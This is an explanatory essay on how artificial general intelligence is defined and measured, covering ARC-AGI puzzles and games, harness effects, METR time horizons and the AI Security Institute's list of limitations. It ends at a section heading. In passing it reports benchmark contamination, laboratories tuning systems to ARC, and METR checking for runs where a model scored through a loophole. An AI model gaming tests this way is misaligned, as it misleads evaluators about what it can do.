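# How far away is artificial general intelligence, and what could stall the approaches to it

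## What artificial general intelligence means and which approaches aim at it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. The term marks a contrast with narrow AI, such as a program that beats every human at chess and can do nothing else. The researcher Ben Goertzel helped bring it into use around 2007, as Todd recounts in *Do we already have AGI?*

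For years the vagueness of the term "AGI" mattered little, because no system came close to it. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called the launch the start of an "AGI era", according to EconoTimes (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry's claims, objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. How far away AGI is depends on how it is defined, and different approaches to building it could stall for different reasons.

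### The vocabulary of machine learning

Most AI systems today come from machine learning. Developers write a program that adjusts parts of itself to fit data, rather than writing out the rules for a task. Researchers call the result a model. The dominant kind is the neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Its adjustable parts, called parameters, are numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. Big models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

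Training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the network makes a prediction about an example, and the training program compares it with the right answer to calculate the loss, a number that is larger when the prediction is worse. The program then uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in the directions that reduce it. After an enormous number of steps, the network predicts well, including, if training has gone as hoped, on examples that weren't in its training data. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train the model or to run it once trained.

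A large language model is a neural network. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of its training, it learns to predict text one word or part of a word at a time. The model gives a probability to every possible next piece, and its loss, a measure of its error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Developers then train the model further to answer questions, reason at length before answering, and act, for instance by running code or operating a web browser.

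Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. This works without a correct solution for the model to copy, as long as the result can be scored. A computer program is easy to score because it either runs or crashes, but a business plan is hard to score.

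Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory during the test. Changing the harness can change the score substantially.

### What the definitions require

Several definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". It does not specify how much work "most" covers or which humans the systems must outperform. Elsewhere OpenAI has used a looser phrase, systems "generally smarter than humans". The principles it issued in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the charter did, as heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

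Surveys need tighter wording, because respondents who picture different machines will give dates that can't be compared. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) uses the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge what is feasible, not what firms would adopt. "Every task" includes physical work, so HLMI requires robots. It does not strictly require generality, since a collection of specialised machines that together covered every task would meet the definition. The survey asked other respondents a similar question about the "full automation of labor", when engineers could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined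 forecast for full automation was 69 years later than the one for HLMI, which shows how much wording can affect the answers.

A stricter test for mental work comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of experts and practised forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets two conditions for a commercially available system. It must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

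In 2023, Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AGI rather than a threshold. Their "Levels of AGI" has one axis for performance and another for generality. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A system at Level 1, "Emerging", is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, describes the higher levels. A system is "Competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" when it outperforms everyone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel faulted the scheme for classing systems as either narrow or general, with nothing in between. They proposed five degrees of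 breadth instead.

Other researchers define AGI by mental abilities rather than jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to equal or surpass a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of its mental skills and the level of each. It derives ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed over a century of analysing test results. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 4 points out of 10 in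 visual processing, and zero in long-term memory storage.

Equal weights and a plain average let a high score in one ability make up for a low score in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy across all the abilities, and compares totals under different exponents p. The natural formula is the generalised mean, ((x₁ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ)/10)^(1/p), where each x is an ability's score between 0 and 1. With p = 1 it is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 its 57%. With p = ½, low scores reduce the total more, and the same ten scores give 49%. As p approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, and GPT-5's single zero, for memory storage, makes the total zero.

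François Chollet, the researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, which counts results regardless of how the agent achieved them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that with unlimited practice or enough built-in knowledge, a system can be highly skilled at any number of tasks yet barely generalise. He defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system started with, how much experience it has had, and how different the new tasks are from that experience. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, uses this idea to define AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

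### One model against the definitions

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is among the strongest models open to the public. Some tests have results only for its predecessor from September, GPT-6 Astra.

Astra falls well short of AGI under definitions based on the work a system can do. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that a model completes alone to a standard a paying client would accept. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites a comparison by Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, in which GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8% and Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%. The research group Epoch AI also tried the models on its staff's regular tasks, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither met the group's standard for employees.

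Low scores are stronger evidence here than high ones would be. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in such benchmarks are better defined and more self-contained than actual jobs. A model could therefore pass nearly all of them and still be unable to take over a profession, but one that fails most of them is unlikely to outperform people at the full work. LEAP's test is harder still, because Astra fails it by trailing good professionals in a single non-physical occupation. HLMI also covers physical work, so falling short at a job such as plumbing is enough to fail that definition.

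Astra's place on DeepMind's scale is less clear. In spring 2026 Todd rated the models of the time "Emerging" because they were still worse than almost everyone at some things, such as managing a project for more than a couple of days or learning from experience beyond about a week's worth of context. Astra is stronger, and if "most tasks" means bounded problems with clear instructions, there is a fair case for rating it "Competent" or higher. But GPT-6 Astra passed only 42.6% of the professional workflows, drawn from 55 sub-industries, in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Nobody can look up a percentile to settle the matter, because existing tests do not cover the breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's successor to the levels.

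In August 2026, the official site for Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability test still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% figure is too old to describe GPT-6 Astra. Memory probably decides whether Astra qualifies anyway, since a system that stores nothing new cannot score above 90%. Forrester, a consultancy, observes that Astra taught itself the rules of unfamiliar games but lost what it had learned when the run ended. A harness can save notes and supply them later, but whether that counts is debatable, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying ability and are wary of strategies that compensate for its absence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this kind of definition is hard to satisfy because a system must match an educated adult across the whole profile of abilities. Under this definition, Astra gets no extra credit for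 doing mathematics far beyond nearly all educated adults.

Astra does best by Chollet's standard. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, ARC Prize's *Results* list GPT-6.2 at 100%, though Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 70.3% with the plainer standard harness. The September version needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call that version AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world often lacks. Chollet's formula gives another reason for caution, since it counts all of a system's experience against it. The moves in a game are a small part of Astra's experience, which includes more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes.

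GPT-6 Astra most clearly qualifies as AGI under Forrester's definition, which doesn't use humans as a benchmark. Forrester counts as AGI any software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building its own tools. Its lowest grade, "competent AGI", requires only effective work within one domain under close supervision. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a much stricter definition among its samples, under which a machine must surpass the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. A forecast of AGI therefore means little unless we know which definition it uses.

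### Five approaches

In *The Master Algorithm* (2015), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos sorted machine-learning researchers into five schools, each with a problem it considers central and a preferred algorithm for solving it.

| Approach | Central problem | Characteristic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Connectionist | Which connections in a network caused an error, and by how much | Backpropagation |
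| Symbolic | How to compose pieces of knowledge into new knowledge | Inverse deduction |
| Evolutionary | How to discover a good structure, and not only good settings for a given one | Genetic programming |
| Bayesian | How to reason under uncertainty | Probabilistic inference |
| Analogical | How to judge which cases are alike | Kernel machines |

Backpropagation, used in training neural networks, applies calculus to trace the error backwards, layer by layer, and calculate how much each parameter contributed to it. Inverse deduction infers general rules from facts. Given that Socrates is human and that Socrates is mortal, it proposes the rule that humans are mortal. Genetic programming keeps a population of programs, discards the worst, copies the best with random changes and exchanges of parts, and repeats. A Bayesian program assigns a probability to each of many hypotheses and updates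 those probabilities as evidence comes in. A kernel machine stores informative examples and classifies a new case by its weighted similarity to them. Domingos hoped for a single algorithm that would unite all five and could learn anything from data.

His scheme describes research traditions, and some important methods don't fit neatly into any of them. Reinforcement learning, for example, can train a neural network or tune a table of rules. Most of the money and recent progress have been in neural networks, and the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the top of ARC Prize's rankings are all large language models.

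Working systems nevertheless combine these approaches. SOAR, which took second place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, uses evolutionary search to find programs, then trains a language model on the record of that search. The method raised open-source results on the first ARC benchmark to as much as 52%. GPT-6 Astra is a neural network, but in ARC's games it wrote out the rules in a compact algebraic shorthand, and when it could run code, it built search programs to plan its moves. Marcus, who has campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade, called this vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and added that nobody yet knows how robust the capability is. An argument that neural networks cannot do something may be correct for a network on its own but not apply to one that can write and run symbolic programs.

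### Four kinds of barrier

A barrier is anything that could stop an approach or greatly slow it. Sceptics and optimists often misunderstand each other because they have different kinds of barrier in mind, and each kind requires different evidence.

Some barriers are limits in principle, meaning that for mathematical reasons a certain type of system cannot do something at any size. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published classic proofs of such limits for the perceptron, an early neural network. One concerns a unit that multiplies each of two inputs by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold t. This unit cannot compute "one or the other but not both". It must stay off when both inputs are off, so t is at least zero. It must switch on for either input alone, so each weight exceeds t, and therefore so does their sum. But then the unit also switches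 on when both inputs are on, which contradicts the requirement that it stay off. The proof is sound, but a network with an extra layer of units can compute the function. To show that such a limit blocks AGI, one would need a proof that covers the systems people build, including their tools, and some evidence that humans can do what it rules out.

Diminishing returns are different, because progress continues but each step takes more resources than the last. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, close to what OpenAI researchers measured in 2020, then ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. But loss is only a proxy for ability, and a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in what a model can do. The telling evidence would be abilities that level off over several generations of models despite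 changes in method. On the Remote Labor Index, scores have risen so far. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a top score of 2.5% at the benchmark's launch and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 has since reached 41.3%.

An approach may also lack an ability outright, so that more of the same brings no improvement. In 2025, memory storage appeared to be such an ability. GPT-5's total score was more than double GPT-4's, but both models scored zero on memory storage. The evidence would be convincing if the score stayed near zero in later generations and no harness could supply the missing ability. A poor harness can make a model look less capable than it is. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the failure to the test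 harness. The score tripled once the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

The remaining kind is a shortage of chips, electricity, money or data. For example, a developer who has already used most of the text people have written cannot find ten times more. A real shortage should cause a slowdown that eases where the resource is plentiful and persists after developers have tried substitutes such as machine-written text. Price also counts as a resource limit. A system that outdid the professionals in every office job but cost six times as much would fail LEAP's test, and cheaper chips alone could make it pass.

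## Tests of learning an unfamiliar task

Most benchmarks measure skills a system already has. The ARC series, which Chollet began in 2019, is meant to measure how well a system learns something new. Chollet argues that a system can be good at a task because its designers built in the right knowledge, because it has had a lot of practice, or because it can work out things that neither prepared it for. A program that stored the answer to every question on an exam would get full marks without working anything out. A high score on a familiar task is therefore weak evidence that a system can work things out. To measure that ability, he argues, researchers need to use tasks that are new to the test-taker and require little prior knowledge, and compare how much experience each test-taker needs to learn them.

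Training data can clearly produce skill, but it is more debatable whether that makes skill the wrong thing to measure. A client who needs a contract translated has little reason to care how the translator learned. The argument against measuring skill also depends on finding tasks that are new to the models, which is difficult when they have been trained on much of the internet.

ARC's tasks draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry, the idea that objects persist and collide, and the sense that some things pursue goals. The newest tests exclude letters, numbers and even conventions such as green for "go", according to ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

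### A puzzle and a game

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of coloured grids. The solver sees a few "before" and "after" pairs, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Here is a small invented puzzle in that format, with # for a coloured cell and a dot for a blank one:

```
Before      After
# # .       # # . # # . . . .
. # .       . # . . # . . . .
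. . #       . . # . . # . . .
            . . . # # . . . .
            . . . . # . . . .
            . . . . . # . . .
            . . . . . . # # .
            . . . . . . . # .
            . . . . . . . . #

New grid
# . #
. # .
. . .
```

The rule is to replace every coloured cell with a copy of the whole small grid, and every blank cell with an empty block of the same size. The answer is a nine-by-nine grid with copies of the new pattern in the top left, the top right and the centre. Each puzzle in the series has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

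ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. An AI is told that it is playing a game and should win, but not how to win. In the game ls20, which anyone can play on ARC Prize's site, the keys move a small block around a maze. One symbol appears in the corner of the screen and another inside a box in the maze. The player has to discover that moving the block onto a certain tile changes the corner symbol, and that the block can enter the box and finish the level only when the two symbols match. Moving uses energy, and a player who runs out loses one of three lives.

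The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. The *ARC-AGI-3* report calculates that random moves win the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries. For later levels, the designers wanted random play to succeed no more than once in 10,000 tries.

### How the scoring works

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player takes and compares them with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is h actions and the AI completes it in a actions, then

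level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

An uncompleted level scores zero. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so the AI can think for any length of time between them. The baseline comes from people playing the game for the first time. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the foundation ranks everyone who completed the level by number of actions and uses the middle player's count, or the higher count of the middle two.

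Suppose five people completed level 4 of a game in 14, 17, 20, 26 and 41 actions. The baseline is 20. An AI that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 0.64, or 64%. If it takes 40 actions, it scores 25%, because squaring makes trial and error expensive. With 16 actions the formula would give 1.56, so the maximum applies and the score is 1.15. (The formula in the technical report applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the report's text and the scoring guide both put the maximum at 1.15.)

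Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. In a game with seven levels, the weights add up to 28, so level 4 makes up 4/28 of the game's score. The AI that took 25 actions there earns about 9 points out of 100 for that level. An AI that fails only the last level can score at most 21/28, or 75%, on the game. The total score is the average over all the games.

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize released data on 342 plays of the public games, and the player finished the whole game in 145 of them (42%). OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would score 48%, so a model that scores 100% does much better than the average person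 in the study.

### The results from 2019 to December 2026

AI systems scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted. Language models did worse. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, although models and their training data had grown enormously in that time.

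Scores had stalled until two changes of method raised them. Competitors used test-time training, which adjusts a network's parameters on the examples in the puzzle before it answers, and reached 53.5% in 2024. In December of that year OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times the compute. The earlier models had lacked an ability that increasing their size barely improved, but this limit came from how neural networks were used rather than from neural networks themselves.

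ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average, up from 30. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. By December, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% and a system that the company Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54%, according to ARC Prize. The leading systems of 2025 proposed an answer, then repeatedly checked and revised it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of 82 approaches, treats this pattern as the year's central theme.

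When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model in the technical report, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI then investigated Sol's low score and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

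OpenAI found that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its reasoning was retained and long histories were condensed (known as compaction). Sol also wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this score with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison is doubtful because the public games are easier than the private ones used for official scores.

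GPT-6 Astra followed in September. On private games, it scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which uses the model company's own settings for memory. The two runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, but that explains little of the gap, since ARC Prize recorded 62.7% and 98.6% with both at maximum effort. Newer models show similar gaps, according to Faisal.

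| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

ARC Prize also runs competitions with stricter rules. Entrants must publish their code and have no internet access during the test, which excludes models such as GPT and Claude. The foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24.03%, and that Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the threshold for that competition's grand prize. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

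*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one top-ranked entry that learns a game without any change to its parameters. The agent tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules. It then writes the confirmed rules, the failed guesses and any reusable code to files, which it can consult after its earlier reasoning is gone. The system runs a heavily compressed open model on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, so strong performance on these games no longer requires a leading company's hardware.

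### Whether memory from a harness counts

Astra had the same parameters in both runs, so an inability to work out the remaining games cannot explain the 62.7%. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long histories. The adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000, which fits OpenAI's earlier finding that a model without its past reasoning wastes effort rediscovering things.

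There is a good case for counting this memory as part of the system. Human testers remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and that does not count as outside help. OpenAI points out that it trains its models with their reasoning retained and that its products work the same way. The settings also contain no information about the games. Chollet accepts much of this. In a reply reported by The Decoder, he distinguished harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" from general settings available to every customer, which he said were fair to use.

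ARC Prize still has reason to be wary of harnesses, because they can contain a person's solution to the problem. To show this, the foundation released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also tested a subtler harness from Duke University, which raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. The *ARC-AGI-3* report concludes that results from specially engineered harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games, let alone to other kinds of task.

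Some harnesses fall between these cases. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened in the game, and use it to plan. The method contains no answers, but people supplied the strategy. The 99% comes from public games, and the team reran low-scoring games on a stronger model and kept the better score.

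The 99.9% score is the better measure of what Astra can do, because ARC Prize objects to harnesses that supply strategy, and the adapter supplies only storage. The standard score is useful for comparing companies on more equal terms. It also shows how well a model does when it must decide for itself what to write down, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads at this. The line between model and harness also shifts over time. Prompting a model to reason step by step began as an outside technique, and OpenAI later built it into its models.

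### From a solved test to general intelligence

When o3 did well on ARC in 2024, Chollet wrote that the test was "not an acid test for AGI", as *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. That paper argues that the puzzles have a very specific structure, since each has a single correct answer and the solver must find the simplest rule that produces it. Many real problems have several acceptable answers, or none that anyone can check. ARC-AGI-3 partly meets this objection by leaving players to discover the goal, but each level still has a definite winning condition.

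Chollet's own premise raises a more serious difficulty, because a system may also gain skill at ARC through training on large amounts of data. A developer can repeatedly have a model generate and solve puzzles, then train on the solutions that prove correct. After millions of examples, hardly any puzzle in the test is really new. The *ARC-AGI-3* report, on which Chollet worked as benchmark designer, suggests that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3, the model correctly matched numbers to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* likewise describes laboratories tuning their systems to the puzzles' logic. Faisal reports that in 2026 a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from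 scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Nobody would call a model that small generally intelligent, yet it scored higher than the 24% that won the competition a year earlier, though on a different set of puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3 is better protected against prior practice. Its designers released only 25 games and kept 110 private, which they deliberately made different from the public ones. Astra's result is therefore evidence of learning within a game, and it counts against the report's April claim that AI reasoning remains tied to what a model already knows. But outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data, so they can't rule out that it practiced on many similar games.

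The scoring also measures efficiency only by the number of moves, not by cost. Astra needed few moves, but the adapter run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved.

Critics of ARC can fairly complain that whenever AI passes the test, a harder one replaces it. ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027. The technical report describes the gap between AI and human ability as "definitionally a moving target". Replacing the tests makes sense given the criterion Chollet proposed at the time of o3, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under that criterion, passing one test removes only one piece of evidence against AGI, since a new test that people pass and AI fails would be further evidence. If designers keep trying to find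 such a test and can't, the case for AGI becomes strong.

The next test, ARC-AGI-4, may not fit that criterion. In April, the report said that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. By December, ARC Prize said AI could work exhaustively through open problems once someone had formalised them, and cited a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge produced while working with Claude. Faisal says ARC-AGI-4 will target what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas. Most people rarely produce ideas that are new to the world, so if the tasks require that, a model could fail them and still learn as well as an ordinary person. The tasks will be informative about AGI in Chollet's sense only if untrained members of the public can do them, as with the earlier tests.

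For now, better evidence against treating success on ARC as AGI comes from other benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored low on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

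## Tests of long, messy and hard-to-grade work

An ARC game is short, and the software registers a win as soon as the player reaches the goal. A professional, in contrast, may spend weeks on one project, learn halfway through that the client wants something else, and never find out whether another approach would have worked better. AI scores low on freelance projects, possibly because the work is long, messy or hard to grade. Progress on these three difficulties has been uneven.

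### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of AI on longer work is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model can keep working, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

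The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. One task, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, involves writing custom graphics-chip code for a trading program without breaking any of its functions. It takes a human programmer about eight hours.

METR first times people on the tasks, hiring professionals with about five years' experience on average and generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI. They earn extra for speed or success and fail if they haven't finished within eight hours, according to the blog emptysqua.re. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses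 estimates.

Next, the model attempts each task six times in a harness. Staff check for runs in which it got the score through a loophole. METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and k are numbers chosen to fit the results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k). With h at 16 hours and k at 1, the model has an 80% chance on four-hour tasks and a 20% chance on 64-hour tasks. If k is only 0.5, success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is just one hour, although the 50% horizon is still 16.

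A model with a 50% success rate may also succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5's 50% time horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From three hours to a working month

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses more tasks, found faster recent progress, with a doubling time of 131 days since 2023.

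In May 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 54 times as long, or about 5.75 doublings away. The horizon would reach that length in 23 months, around April 2028, if it doubled every four months, or in 40 months, around September 2029, if it doubled every seven.

METR has since added much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. If the one-week figure is for a 50% success rate, as METR's headline figures usually are, two more doublings would bring it to a month in mid-2027. The date therefore depends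 about as much on the required success rate as on the doubling time.

All these dates assume that the doubling continues steadily. METR reports that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It has seen no slowdown, but early data can't show when growth would level off if it eventually does. The calculation also treats every doubling as an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AIs, finds that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between length and difficulty is close to regular, which is somewhat reassuring for forecasts that start at three hours.

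The measure becomes uncertain for long tasks because the suite has few of them. The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. When a model solves most of the tasks in the suite, the point where its success falls to 50% lies beyond most of the data, so a few results can change it substantially. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in the November update help, but their human times are mostly estimates, since few people have been paid to spend weeks on a test.

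ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human completion times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less stable, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month rate, so it would not change the forecast much. A changing bias would matter more. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, for example, the doubling time itself could be wrong, and ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

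### The AI Security Institute's list of limitations

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, names task length as one of several barriers between current models and AI that could automate most mental work. To identify these barriers, it interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, reviewed the literature and held a workshop with its own researchers. Most of the interviewees thought that scaling up large language models would be enough to reach AGI. AISI acknowledges that its list therefore leaves out much of what people who think AGI needs a different approach would say. The full report names eight limitations, and the summary, *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, describes six.

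| Limitation | Evidence that would show progress |
|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Officially judged wins in contests that a computer can't grade, such as essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer time horizons, including outside software, and signs that models keep themselves on task |
| Complex environments | Success in field tests outside controlled conditions |
| Reliability | Better scores on long chains of reasoning and on tests for false statements |
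| Adaptability | Better use of long contexts, and models that adapt their own parameters in real products |
| Original insight | More AI hypotheses that prove correct, and AI-written papers in leading journals |

Progress on long tasks has been faster than AISI assumed. AISI used the seven-month doubling time and expected AI to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability by 2030. At the time, people still did better than AI on anything that took more than a few hours, which is no longer true of well-specified software tasks.

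AI's capacity for original insight has changed even more. Most of the interviewees called its absence a major shortcoming and complained that AI scientists recycled old ideas or chased uninteresting ones. That criticism is out of date for mathematics, given the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced while working with Claude. But at OpenAI, people still chose which ideas to pursue and set the priorities. The company's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

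AI systems have become better at adapting within a single run, as the ARC games showed, but learning that lasts remains a separate problem. Whether the other three limitations have eased depends heavily on what one counts as evidence.

### Why hard-to-verify work lags

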